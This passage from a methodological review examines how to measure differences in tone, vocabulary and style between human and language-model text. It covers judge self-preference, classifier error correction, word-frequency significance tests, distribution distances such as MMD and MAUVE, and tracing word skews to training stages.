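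*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, favor their own answers. Each model answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. Because this compares rankings of the same answer, writing good answers would not by itself make a model look biased. All eight models showed the preference, with or without a list of grading criteria.

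The preference extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four older families of open models judge pairs of answers. The Yi judge favoured its own family by 7.6 percentage points, giving Yi answers 49.7% of the available support when the other judges gave the same answers 42.1%. Without that comparison, 49.7% would look impartial. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found advantages of 3.8 and 2.6 points for two families.

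Predictability may explain part of the family effect. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave tokens in same-family answers about twice the probability, on average, that they gave tokens in other answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues caution that this does not prove causation.

Truncation removes improbable words, so model text is likely to be more predictable than human text to any judge. If judges reward predictable text, they may all favour model text, and comparing the judges would not reveal a preference they all share. Ansari and colleagues cite a study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, which found that model judges may prefer AI-written clinical answers to human ones. The preference seemed to depend mainly on length and language. In one experiment, long answers scored well even when the researchers paired them with unrelated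 questions.

The judges in these studies assessed quality, so the results don't show how large the bias would be for warmth or certainty. It could be smaller, because judging hedging depends less on taste. Still, *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), which studied feedback written by people and machines, concludes that models cannot yet replace human judges without bias. Using judges from several developers, hiding the source of each text and having people rate a sample from both corpora are sensible precautions. Rating texts one at a time also avoids the order effects that occur when judges compare pairs. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judges changed their choice of winner 55% of the time.

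### How uneven errors create a skew

Suppose that 10% of the sentences in both a human and a model corpus are truly admiring. A classifier catches 80% of them in each corpus, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other human sentences and 15% of the other model sentences. Perhaps the model often uses words such as "valuable" in sentences that admire nothing. The measured rates are:

human: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%

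model: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 21.5%

The model seems 1.7 times as admiring as people, although the true rates are equal. Collecting more text would only make this false difference more statistically significant.

Hand-labelled samples from each corpus can correct the error. Suppose people read 200 flagged and 200 unflagged sentences from each corpus, chosen at random, and find the following:

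| | Human corpus | Model corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sentences that are truly admiring | 128 of 200 (64%) | 74 of 200 (37%) |
| Unflagged sentences that are truly admiring | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) |

To estimate the true rate, we apply these percentages to the flagged and unflagged shares of each corpus:

human: 0.125 × 0.64 + 0.875 × 0.025 = 10.2%

model: 0.215 × 0.37 + 0.785 × 0.025 = 9.9%

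The difference has shrunk from 9 points to 0.3, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way. These 800 labels are enough to show that the 9-point difference was false, but not to rule out a real difference of 2 points.

If the classifier's error rates are already known, the formula from the first section gives the same answer. For the model corpus, it is (0.215 − 0.15) ÷ (0.80 − 0.15), or 10%. Each corpus needs its own error rates. Using the human corpus's error rates for the model corpus would give (0.215 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 22%, which would make the false difference larger.

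Validating the classifier only on human text would miss the problem. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement and is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. They originally used it to compare two human coders, but according to *LLM-assisted sentiment analysis for integrated computational and qualitative mixed methods education research* (2026), they now also use it to compare a person with a language model. In this example, kappa between the classifier and the true labels would be about 0.68 for the human sentences, which many researchers would accept, but only 0.43 for the model sentences.

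Labelers should not know which corpus each sentence comes from. Otherwise, someone who expects a chatbot to gush may label its neutral sentences as admiring.

### Emotions in academic writing

Mansfield and colleagues used a GoEmotions classifier on an expanded version of the Human-AI Parallel English corpus, which Reinhart and colleagues had built for their study of grammar. The new version has continuations by 12 models instead of six. Across all registers, GPT-4o expressed approval and admiration about twice as often as people did. The difference was larger in academic writing:

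| Writer | Approval | Admiration | Optimism | Disapproval | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 16.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 21.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.8% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 20.1% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 73.0% |

The percentages for GPT-4o add up to more than 100 because a sentence can express several emotions.

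GPT-5 Mini's writing was much flatter in tone than GPT-4o's and showed slightly less admiration than the human texts. But it still expressed approval about twice as often as the human texts did, and optimism nearly three times as often.

Uneven classifier errors are less likely to explain the gap in approval than the gap in admiration. Suppose people and GPT-4o express approval equally often, and the classifier detects the same share of it in both. To produce the measured gap, its false-alarm rate on sentences that don't express approval would have to be at least 23 percentage points higher for GPT-4o than for people, which would be a very large error. For admiration, a difference of about 5 points would be enough.

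Sentence length could also explain some of the gap. Longer sentences have more room for an approving phrase, and The Economist's journalists found that models write longer sentences than people do. Comparing sentences of similar length would show how much of the gap length explains.

Mansfield and colleagues also argue that GPT-4o hedges its approval less than human writers do. They contrast a human sentence in which mobility "may, in turn, have a positive impact" with a GPT-4o sentence about an approach that "fosters a more nuanced appreciation of the Earth's complex systems". The classifier labelled both as approval. The pair illustrates the claim well, but testing it would require counting hedges in a large sample of approving sentences.

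### Rewritten arguments

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked models to improve student essays and short argumentative texts, and report that the models made the English texts more negative.

The change was small, however. For the Llama 3.1 model Huber and Niklaus examined most closely, average sentiment fell from 0.132 to 0.114 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Just under half of the texts became more negative by at least 20% of their original score, but more than a quarter became more positive by at least as much. They conclude that the model tended to move texts towards a neutral tone.

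Their percentages are hard to interpret because they divide each change by the original text's score, which can be close to zero. If a text's score falls from 0.001 to −0.02, the change is −2,100%, although no reader would notice it. One such essay brought the average change for a set of 402 student essays to −1,158%. The average changes for three successive drafts of another set of essays were −11%, +1% and +41%, so even the direction was inconsistent.

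The problem is clearest in the German texts, for which the classifier gave separate probabilities that a text was positive, negative or neutral. The average percentage change was above zero for all three, even though probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all rise. Averaging the differences in scores instead of the percentage changes avoids this.

### Scientific papers and their paraphrases

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, published in May 2026, compared the tone of language-processing papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later papers had more words associated with anger and fewer associated with trust. But trust words did not decline when GPT-3.5 paraphrased 3,000 earlier passages. The decline in the papers may therefore have come from new topics or conventions, or from assistants that behave differently from GPT-3.5.

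The anger words need a similar check. The noun "challenge" was 2.7 times as common in the paraphrases as in the originals. If a word list counts "challenge" as an anger word, a paper that describes "the challenges of translation" will score higher for anger than one that describes "the problems of translation".

In the same study, 20 researchers compared pairs of original and paraphrased passages. They tended to find the paraphrases clearer and more exciting, but showed no significant preference for either version on trustworthiness. Counting the trust words in a text doesn't measure how much readers trust it, which requires asking them.

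### Why the results differ

The studies gave the models different tasks. A model that continues an academic text can add its own evaluations, while a model that improves an essay starts from the author's opinions and usually keeps them. Published papers include text written without help and text written with many kinds of assistance, so an effect that is strong in model text may be weak or absent in them.

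A model whose tone never changed could still seem more emotional than people in one register and less emotional in another. If it is mildly positive everywhere, it will seem enthusiastic beside human academic writing, which is mostly neutral, and flat beside social-media posts, which are often more emotional. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, had models continue and answer Twitter and Reddit posts about climate change, and found that the models tended to moderate negative emotion. Huber and Niklaus's student texts were already positive, and the model made them slightly more neutral. All these results are compatible with a moderate, mildly positive tone that varies less between registers than people's does.

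The instruments also measure different things. Suppose a student writes, "Self-driving cars are amazing and I love them", and a model changes this to "Self-driving cars can offer meaningful benefits." A sentiment score would probably fall, because "amazing" and "love" are gone. A GoEmotions classifier might change its label from love to approval. One researcher could then correctly report that the model made the text less positive, and another that it made the text more approving.

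The four studies that compared human and model text also used different models and no common set of texts, so they cannot show how much each factor contributes. To find out, researchers could have a single model both continue and rewrite the same essays and academic papers, then apply every instrument to all the results. If approval rises in the continuations but not in the rewrites, the task matters. If sentiment falls while approval rises in the same rewrites, at least part of the disagreement comes from the instruments.

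## Testing whether a difference exceeds ordinary human variation

A significance test estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if only chance were involved. This probability is the *p*-value, and researchers usually call a difference significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. With large corpora, the standard tests for word counts give significant results for many words, even when both corpora come from the same source.

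In *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, Kilgarriff (2005) randomly split 820 long texts from the British National Corpus, a collection of British English, into two halves, so any difference between them was accidental. He compared their word frequencies with a chi-squared test, which rests on the same assumptions as log-likelihood. If the words had been random draws, each count would have added about 0.5 to the test statistic on average, and a contribution of 3.94 would have been significant at the 0.5% level. For the ten most common words, the average contribution was 18.76.

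Kilgarriff argues that people never choose words at random, so with enough data a test will reject the assumption of randomness for almost any word. He concludes that such tests are rarely useful on large corpora. Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, agree that the assumption is wrong but think better tests can solve the problem.

Chi-squared and log-likelihood tests assume that each word is drawn independently. But words in a text depend on each other, since a novelist who names a character Matilda will use the name repeatedly. Lijffijt and colleagues compared 203 works of fiction by men with 206 by women. "Matilda" occurred 57 times per million words in the men's texts and 20 times in the women's, and both tests gave a *p*-value below 0.0001. However, all 408 uses by men came from a single text. Three tests that treat each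 text as one observation gave *p*-values from 0.19 to 0.78.

Common words have the same problem. The men used "I" 17,482 times per million words and the women 16,864 times. The difference was highly significant in a chi-squared test, but a test based on whole texts gave a *p*-value of 0.52.

To find out how often each test goes wrong, Lijffijt and colleagues repeatedly divided fiction texts at random into two groups of 200. Since such groups differ only by chance, a sound test should give a *p*-value below 0.05 in about 5% of the divisions, below 0.10 in about 10%, and so on. Log-likelihood departed from this pattern for 65% of the 3,302 words tested. The best text-based tests departed from it for only 3.6% of the words, all of which were rare or concentrated in a few texts. Log-likelihood worked well for frequent words when the researchers shuffled individual words instead of whole texts,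 so the problem is that it treats words from the same text as independent.

### Resampling whole texts

One of the best text-based tests in that experiment was the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. The researcher draws texts at random from the human corpus, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample has as many texts as the original. The researcher does the same with the model corpus, compares the word's rates in the two new samples, and repeats the procedure thousands of times. To get the *p*-value, the researcher takes the share of rounds in which the order of the two rates reverses, counting each tie as half, and doubles it. The middle 95% of the resampled ratios gives a confidence interval for the rate ratio.

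We can try this on word A from an earlier section. Its 40 uses in the model corpus fell in two of 2,000 texts (say 20 in each), and its two uses in the human corpus fell in two of 2,000. Fisher's exact test, which ignores this clustering, gives a probability of 4 in 10 billion for a split this uneven. When we resample the model texts, about 13.5% of rounds omit both texts containing the word, and in most of those rounds the human rate is higher. The resulting *p*-value is about 0.25, so the evidence that the model prefers this word is weak.

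When each human text is matched with a model version on the same topic, the researcher should draw the two as a pair. If the model answered each prompt several times, the researcher should draw whole prompts and keep all the answers to each one together. Treating the answers as separate texts overstates the evidence. With *m* answers per prompt and a correlation of *ρ* between the rates in two answers to the same prompt, the variance of the average rate is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be for independent texts. For ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large, so a thousand texts from a hundred prompts carry about as much information as 270 independent ones.

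*Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics* argues more generally that corpora do not meet the assumptions needed to draw conclusions about a whole language from a sample. This objection applies mainly to the human side of our comparison, because nobody draws news articles at random from all English writing. Software does draw a model's words at random from known probabilities, unless decoding is greedy. A significant difference from a corpus of BBC articles is therefore evidence about BBC articles and perhaps similar journalism.

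### Correcting for many comparisons

If a researcher tests 10,000 words that people and a model use equally often, about 500 will be significant at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each word would need a *p*-value below 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%.

In *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models*, Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied the Bonferroni correction to tests of 97 verbs that four language models favour. They compared reports from an introductory statistics course in 2021–22 with reports from 2024–25. Of the 97 verbs, 39 had become significantly more common and 4 less common, at a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 97, or about 0.0005. "Enhance" rose from 14 uses to 122.

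The correction accounts for the number of verbs tested but not for repetition within a report, because the underlying test counted words. Some of the 39 results might disappear if the researchers resampled whole reports. They could not test "underscore" because it never appeared in the earlier reports, though it appeared 35 times in the later ones. A bootstrap that compares rates can handle zero counts like this.

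Bonferroni is so strict that, with thousands of words, it can miss many real differences. Lijffijt and colleagues instead controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the words declared significant. The usual procedure sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th one with 0.05 × *k* ÷ *m*. It finds the largest *p*-value that is at or below its threshold, then declares that word and all those ranked before it significant. Suppose ten words have *p*-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.019, with the other six above 0.1. The first four thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so four words are significant. Only two would be significant under Bonferroni, which requires a *p*-value of 0.005 or less.

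Among words that both the men and the women used at least 5,000 times, the bootstrap test, corrected for multiple comparisons, found 74 differences. The chi-squared test with the same correction flagged at least 53 more words that the bootstrap did not. Correcting for multiple comparisons therefore does not remove the errors that come from treating words as independent.

Combining the bootstrap with Bonferroni requires a lot of computing. With 9,999 rounds, the smallest *p*-value that Lijffijt and colleagues' formula can give is 1 in 10,000. A study of 10,000 words would need about 200,000 rounds before any word could count as significant after the correction.

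### The Charles University benchmark

Even a sound test shows only that a difference exists, not that it is large. Judging its size requires a baseline of how much human texts differ from each other, and the choice of those texts affects the answer.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, compared the opening of each human text with its human continuation. They used the collections described in an earlier section, in which models continued each text from its first 500 words. They scored both human parts and the model continuation on Biber's six dimensions of register for English, and on eight similar dimensions for Czech. The study covered 16 models, several with more than one prompt or temperature.

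Human texts change as they go on. From the first part to the second, the English texts moved by an average of 1.5 points from the involved towards the informational end of Biber's first dimension. A model that moves by a similar amount may be doing what a person would do. The score for each dimension *d* is

*b*_*d* = average of (human continuation − model continuation) ÷ standard error of (human continuation − human opening)

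and the overall score for a model is the length of the vector formed by these values, √(*b*₁² + *b*₂² + … + *b*₆²) for English. The researchers estimated the uncertainty by resampling. For significance they applied a Bonferroni correction for 198 tests in English, 33 versions of model text on six dimensions.

Dividing by a standard error makes the score rise with the number of texts, because the standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of that number. Suppose a model's continuations differ from human ones by 3 points on average, and the differences between human halves have a standard deviation of 10. With 500 texts, the standard error is 0.45 and the score is 6.7. With 2,000 texts, the score is 13.4, although the model's writing hasn't changed. The score is therefore not an effect size. Dividing by the standard deviation would give 0.3 in both cases.

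The highest overall scores in English were only slightly above 40. With about 500 texts, a score of 40 is still a substantial distance, about 1.8 standard deviations of the difference between human halves (40 ÷ √500). Most models' English texts were more informational, less abstract and more explicit in their references than the human texts, but close to them on the narrative and on-line elaboration dimensions.

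The base version of Llama 3.1 405B scored best in English. Its continuations differed from the human ones about as much as the two human parts differed from each other. Davinci-002, an older base model from OpenAI, also did well, though it shifted significantly on three dimensions. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts. The tuned version of GPT-3.5 differed from the completion version mainly in fiction and was about the same in journalism and academic writing, a pattern that an average over all genres would hide.

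Claude 3 Opus had the best overall score in Czech, close to 40, which is about as high as the worst scores in English. Milička and colleagues conclude that models imitate Czech less well than English. The scores alone are not enough to establish this, because they also depend on the number of texts and on how much the human halves vary. Using eight dimensions instead of six would also lengthen the vector by about 15%, even if the average shift per dimension were the same. Better evidence is that neither davinci-002 nor either version of Llama 3.1 produced usable Czech text.

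The system prompt had a large effect on GPT-3.5. With the long prompt from ChatGPT, its English style was closer to GPT-4's and GPT-4o's than to its own style with a short instruction. The long prompt put it near the bottom of the English ranking but in the top quarter of the Czech one. Part of the effect may come from the position of the instruction to continue, which came after the human text in the long-prompt version and before it in the short one.

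Temperature had no consistent effect, and texts by the same model at temperatures 0 and 1 usually had similar profiles. One exception was GPT-3.5 in completion mode, which did very well in English at temperature 1 but came second to last at temperature 0. The researchers had to omit some models at temperature 0 in Czech because those models kept repeating one sentence or paragraph endlessly, so the comparison leaves out the cases where temperature mattered most.

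### Equal averages and different spread

A benchmark based on average differences can give a perfect score to a model that writes far more uniformly than people do. Suppose one human text has 20 nominalizations per thousand words and another has 40, while two model texts have 30 each. Both pairs average 30, so the average difference is zero, even though neither model text has a rate close to that of either human text.

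Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is a distance between two collections that takes spread into account. It begins with a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two texts. A common choice is

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−*d*² ÷ 2*σ*²)

where *d* is the distance between the texts' feature values and *σ* is a constant called the bandwidth. The similarity is 1 for identical values and approaches 0 as they move apart. In words, the squared MMD is the average similarity among the human texts, plus the average similarity among the model texts, minus twice the average similarity between human and model texts. For *m* human texts *x* and *n* model texts *y*,

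MMD² = (1 ÷ *m*²) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + (1 ÷ *n*²) Σ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) − (2 ÷ *mn*) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

where each sum covers all pairs, including each text paired with itself. In the example, let *σ* be 10. Texts that differ by 10 nominalizations have a similarity of 0.607, and texts that differ by 20 have 0.135. The human average is (1 + 1 + 0.135 + 0.135) ÷ 4, or 0.568. The model average is 1, because its texts are identical, and the average between the groups is 0.607. The result is 0.568 + 1 − 1.213, or about 0.35. If the model had written one text with 20 nominalizations and one with 40, it would have been 0.

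### Seven models in five registers

In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth and colleagues applied this distance to all 67 of Biber's features at once. They standardized each feature against the human texts and set the bandwidth to the median distance between those texts. They tested seven tuned open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, at temperature 1 without truncation. The prompts described the situation, for example with a story idea or a paper's abstract, and the models had to infer the appropriate style. In the Charles University study, by contrast, the prompts contained human text to continue. All texts were about 400 words long.

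For the baseline, the researchers repeatedly drew two separate samples of 600 texts from the same human corpus and calculated the MMD² between them. The upper limit of the 95% range was about 0.0025 in every register. Every model was farther than this from the human texts in every register, but the order of the models changed:

| Register | Human texts | Closest to the human texts |
|---|---|---|
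| Conversation | transcripts of British speech | Qwen 3 |
| Academic writing | introductions to language-processing papers | Apertus 70B |
| Instructions | wikiHow articles | Apertus 70B |
| Stories | Reddit posts | Qwen 3 |
| News | BBC articles | Qwen 3 |

The two Qwen models have 8 and 32 billion parameters, so the largest models were not always the most human-like. Relative to the baseline, the models differed from people much more in conversation than in instructions.

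Showing the models one to three human examples usually brought their writing only a little closer to the human texts. The exception was the small Llama 3.1 8B, whose stories and news became much closer. No model reached the human range even with examples.

Nieth and colleagues also tested whether the results depended on the wording of the prompt. They tried four alternative versions that differed in order, tone and phrasing. The distances changed but the ranking of the models did not, and the correlations between versions were at least 0.985. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the prompt's wording in conversation, the only register they tested in this way. The alternatives gave the models the same information about the speakers and the situation, so the test does not show what would happen with a vaguer prompt.

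In four of the five registers, features tended to vary less across the models' texts than across people's, although two models matched human variability in academic writing. In conversation, features varied more across the models' texts. Comparing averages would not have shown either pattern, which supports the choice of measure.

The baseline of 0.0025 mostly reflects sampling error. The formula pairs each text with itself, which pushes the result above zero even when both samples come from the same source. If the average similarity between different texts is 0.6, this adds about (2 ÷ 600) × 0.4, or 0.0013, for samples of 600. Larger samples would bring the baseline closer to zero. A distance above 0.0025 therefore shows that a model's texts differ from a fresh sample of BBC articles, but not that they differ more than another news outlet's articles would. Measuring the distance between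 two news outlets with the same features and bandwidth would provide that comparison.

### MAUVE

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), an older distance, compares texts using a language model's internal representations instead of grammatical features. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and groups similar embeddings into clusters. It then compares how the human texts (*P*) and the model texts (*Q*) are spread over the clusters.

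A model can go wrong by writing texts that people would not, or by failing to write the kinds of text that people do. To measure both errors, MAUVE mixes the human and model distributions in some proportion and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from the mixture. For the human texts, this is Σ *P* ln(*P* ÷ *R*) over all clusters, where *P* is a cluster's share of the human texts and *R* is its share of the mixture. Suppose human texts divide evenly between two clusters, while 90% of the model's texts fall in the first. An equal mixture has 70% in the first cluster and 30% in the second, and the divergences are 0.087 for the human texts and 0.116 for the model's. Repeating this for all proportions gives a curve, and the area under it is rescaled to give a score with a maximum of 1, which means that the distributions are identical.

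In tests with GPT-2, a model from 2019, greedy decoding scored 0.02, ordinary sampling 0.88 and top-*p* sampling 0.94. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's judgments of how human-like the texts were.

MAUVE is less suitable for detecting skewed vocabulary. Top-*p* sampling removes improbable words that people use, yet it scored higher than ordinary sampling, probably because it also prevents incoherent passages. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that MAUVE's clusters respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several kinds of surface change. A model could therefore overuse many individual words without lowering its score much.

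Later work also found technical problems with MAUVE. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score depends on the number of texts and clusters, and that it had not stabilized even with 5,000 texts. The standard version also failed to detect random words inserted near the beginning of a text. According to *ACTG-ARL* (2025), some studies used embedding models that read only the first 75 to 256 tokens by default, and weaker embedding models can inflate the score. MAUVE scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

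Kornhardt and colleagues also show that averages can hide repetition across texts. As they replaced more of a sample with copies of a single text, the average variety within each text stayed the same, and the average predictability, another common measure of quality, improved. They propose a distance that represents each text by all of its internal states instead of a single embedding, and report that it agrees better with human rankings than MAUVE does.

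### Classifier accuracy

A classifier's accuracy can also serve as a distance and is easier to interpret. In the procedure described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016), the researcher mixes equal numbers of texts from two sources, trains a classifier on one part and tests it on the rest. If the sources are identical, accuracy should be close to 50%. With 200 test texts, anything above about 56% is significant at the 5% level, and with 10,000 the threshold is about 51%. Unlike the Charles University score, accuracy does not rise just because the test set is larger, though the estimate becomes more precise.

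Accuracy depends on the type of classifier, however. In the example with 20, 40, 30 and 30 nominalizations, logistic regression, which adds up weighted feature values, would do no better than chance because the averages are equal. A decision tree could learn that texts with 25 to 35 nominalizations come from the model. Nieth and colleagues' logistic regression on Biber's features was between 92% and 99% accurate within each register. A single classifier for all five registers reached 88%, perhaps because a rate typical of a model in one register can be normal for people in another.

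These figures also need a baseline that compares humans with each other. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* provides one for its essays on a single question. Using four measures of vocabulary, a classifier distinguished ChatGPT's essays from human ones with 97% accuracy, compared with 64% for always guessing "human". The same type of classifier could not distinguish native speakers of English from other writers (44% accuracy, with chance at 50%) or identify which of four levels of education a writer had (26%, with chance at 25%). Each of these human tests used only about 50 essays, so they could have missed small differences between the groups, but any such differences must be far smaller than the difference between people and ChatGPT.

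Other groups of people are much easier to tell apart. Colando and colleagues also trained a classifier on Biber's features to distinguish pre-ChatGPT student reports, published articles by statisticians, and academic text from four language models. It was 99.5% accurate overall and confused students with statisticians in only 5 of 243 human texts. Since two groups of people can differ this clearly, near-perfect accuracy does not prove that a text source falls outside the human range.

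Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, it cannot show which of two easily recognized differences is larger, but the classifier's internal scores can. Of the variation the classifier relied on, 95.6% lay along a scale that mainly separated model text from both human groups, and 4.4% lay along one that separated experts from students and models. By this measure, model text differed much more from the students' and experts' writing than those two groups' writing differed from each other. But the models had continued papers from many academic fields, while both human groups wrote about statistics and data, so subject matter may explain part of the gap.

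## Finding the stage of training at which a skew appears

People often explain a skew by saying that it came from the training data. But a model learns from several kinds of data, and a word can be rare in one kind and common in another. OLMo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute published the data along with a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, describe what went into its assistant version, OLMo 3 Instruct:

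| Kind of data | Amount | Who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | about 6 trillion tokens | mostly people |
| Demonstrations for instruction tuning | about 2.2 million examples | several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 |
| Preference comparisons | about 260,000 pairs | mostly other models |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | about 105,000 | the model itself writes the answers |

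Human raters seem to have played little part in the preference comparisons. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a fixed rule set the preferred answer in 125,000 of the pairs. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose the winner and loser from a pool of 23 open models. The older OLMo 2 also learned from preferences between its own answers (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

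A model trained on other models' text can pick up their writing habits. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on other models' written reasoning use words such as "wait" far more often than models trained by reinforcement learning alone.

Most reference corpora differ from the data used at each stage of a model's training. PubMed abstracts or BBC articles may form a tiny part of its pretraining text, but they are not its demonstrations or preference comparisons. A word that is rare in PubMed could still be common in the two million examples used to train the model to answer questions.

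### Splitting a skew into three parts

Suppose a tuned model uses a word 60 times per million words and its base model uses it 15 times. The rate is 14 in the pretraining text and 10 in the reference corpus. We can split the skew as follows:

tuned − reference = (tuned − base) + (base − training corpus) + (training corpus − reference)

50 = 45 + 1 + 4

The equation always holds because the base model's rate and the training corpus's rate are each added once and subtracted once. The first part, 45, is the change after pretraining. The second, 1, is the difference between the base model's text and its training corpus, which can come from decoding or imperfect learning. The third, 4, is a difference between two collections of text and doesn't depend on the model.

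Choosing another reference corpus changes only the third part. If the reference rate were 40, the skew would be 20 = 45 + 1 − 26. If it were 60, there would be no skew, even though tuning had quadrupled the model's use of the word. Ratios can be split the same way, except that the parts are multiplied instead of added: 6 = 4 × 1.07 × 1.4.

Two findings suggest that the second part may be small. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that word frequency, the frequency of short word sequences and similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that base models gave to words. As reported earlier, the base versions of Llama 3 also used most grammatical features at close to human rates. However, greedy decoding can still make the second part large.

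### When the split misleads

The arithmetic is always right, but the parts have these meanings only if the four rates are comparable.

Using different prompts for the base and tuned models can distort the comparison. If the base model continues an abstract while the tuned model answers "Explain this study", the measured difference between the models includes the difference between abstracts and explanations. Giving both models the same opening to continue reduces this problem.

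Differences in register can distort the second part even more. A pretraining corpus contains recipes, forum posts and product pages as well as abstracts. Suppose the word occurs 14 times per million in the whole corpus but 100 times per million in the abstracts it contains. A base model that has learned to write abstracts perfectly will use the word 100 times per million, and the second part will be 86 instead of 0. Counting the word only in training documents that match the model's task corrects this.

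*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared models' answers on a range of topics with samples from the Pile and Dolma, two large pretraining corpora. Headings were about 2,100 times as frequent in a small tuned OLMo model's answers as in its pretraining corpus. Mahapatra attributes much of the excess in such features to the setting, because people mostly ask assistants for explanations, which have more headings than other text.

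Mahapatra also found no significant difference between the base and tuned models in any of four pairs, and concludes that tuning does not make the skew worse. The data do not support this conclusion, because the average ratio to the corpus rose in three of the four pairs, including from 8 to 105 in OLMo. With only 24 features whose ratios vary widely, a test can easily miss a difference of that size.

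A third problem arises when the pretraining text includes the output of older assistants. Suppose people use the word 6 times per million words and assistants 400 times, and assistants wrote 2% of the corpus. The corpus rate is then 0.98 × 6 + 0.02 × 400, or about 14. The third part of the split is still 4, but it comes entirely from the older assistants' text, even though it looks like an ordinary difference between human texts. The people in the corpus use the word less than those in the reference corpus do. Counting the word separately in documents from before ChatGPT would reveal this.

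### Searching for the cause of "delve"

Juzek and Ward wanted to know why ChatGPT-3.5 overused the 21 words left by the procedure described in the first section. These "focal words" are inflected forms of 14 lemmas. They include four forms of "delve", three of "underscore" and two of "showcase", as well as "intricate", "realm", "groundbreaking" and "advancements". The paper, which Juzek and Ward presented at the COLING conference in January 2025, lists several possible causes:

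- the pretraining text
- the data for later training
- the model's architecture
- algorithms, such as the one that divides text into tokens
- the scientific context of the request
- human feedback
- settings such as temperature

They found no evidence that the pretraining text was responsible. ChatGPT's training corpus is secret, so they compared its abstracts with PubMed, arXiv, Wikipedia and a collection of news texts, and report that ChatGPT used the words far more often than any of the four. This is true of most of the words, but in their own figures "surpasses", "surpassing" and "realm" were more common in arXiv abstracts than in ChatGPT's, and "boasts" was more common in news. More importantly, all four collections are reference corpora, not ChatGPT's actual training data. The comparison therefore makes it less likely that ChatGPT simply reproduced the frequencies in its pretraining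 text, but cannot rule it out, and it provides little evidence about the demonstrations used to train it.

Juzek and Ward tested the popular theory that "delve" came from human raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word may be more common. They found no support for it in the International Corpus of English, which covers many national varieties, but the test was weak because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties. A word used once per million words would appear about once in such a sample, so even a threefold difference between countries would be hard to detect.

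To test architecture and algorithms, they gave base and tuned versions of Llama 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions of them. They measured per-word entropy, which they interpret as how "surprising" a model finds a text:

| Model | Human abstracts | ChatGPT's abstracts | Human minus ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 1.616 | 1.633 | −0.017 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 1.051 | 0.886 | 0.165 |
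| Llama 3, base | 1.862 | 1.928 | −0.066 |
| Llama 3, tuned | 1.174 | 1.165 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.854 | 1.838 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 1.731 | 1.653 | 0.078 |

In each pair, the last column is higher for the tuned version, so tuning made ChatGPT's abstracts less surprising to the model relative to human ones. The two versions of a model share an architecture, so the change points to instruction tuning or preference learning. But the abstracts also differ in sentence structure and organization, and the measure does not show how much of the change comes from the focal words. Llama is also only a stand-in for ChatGPT.

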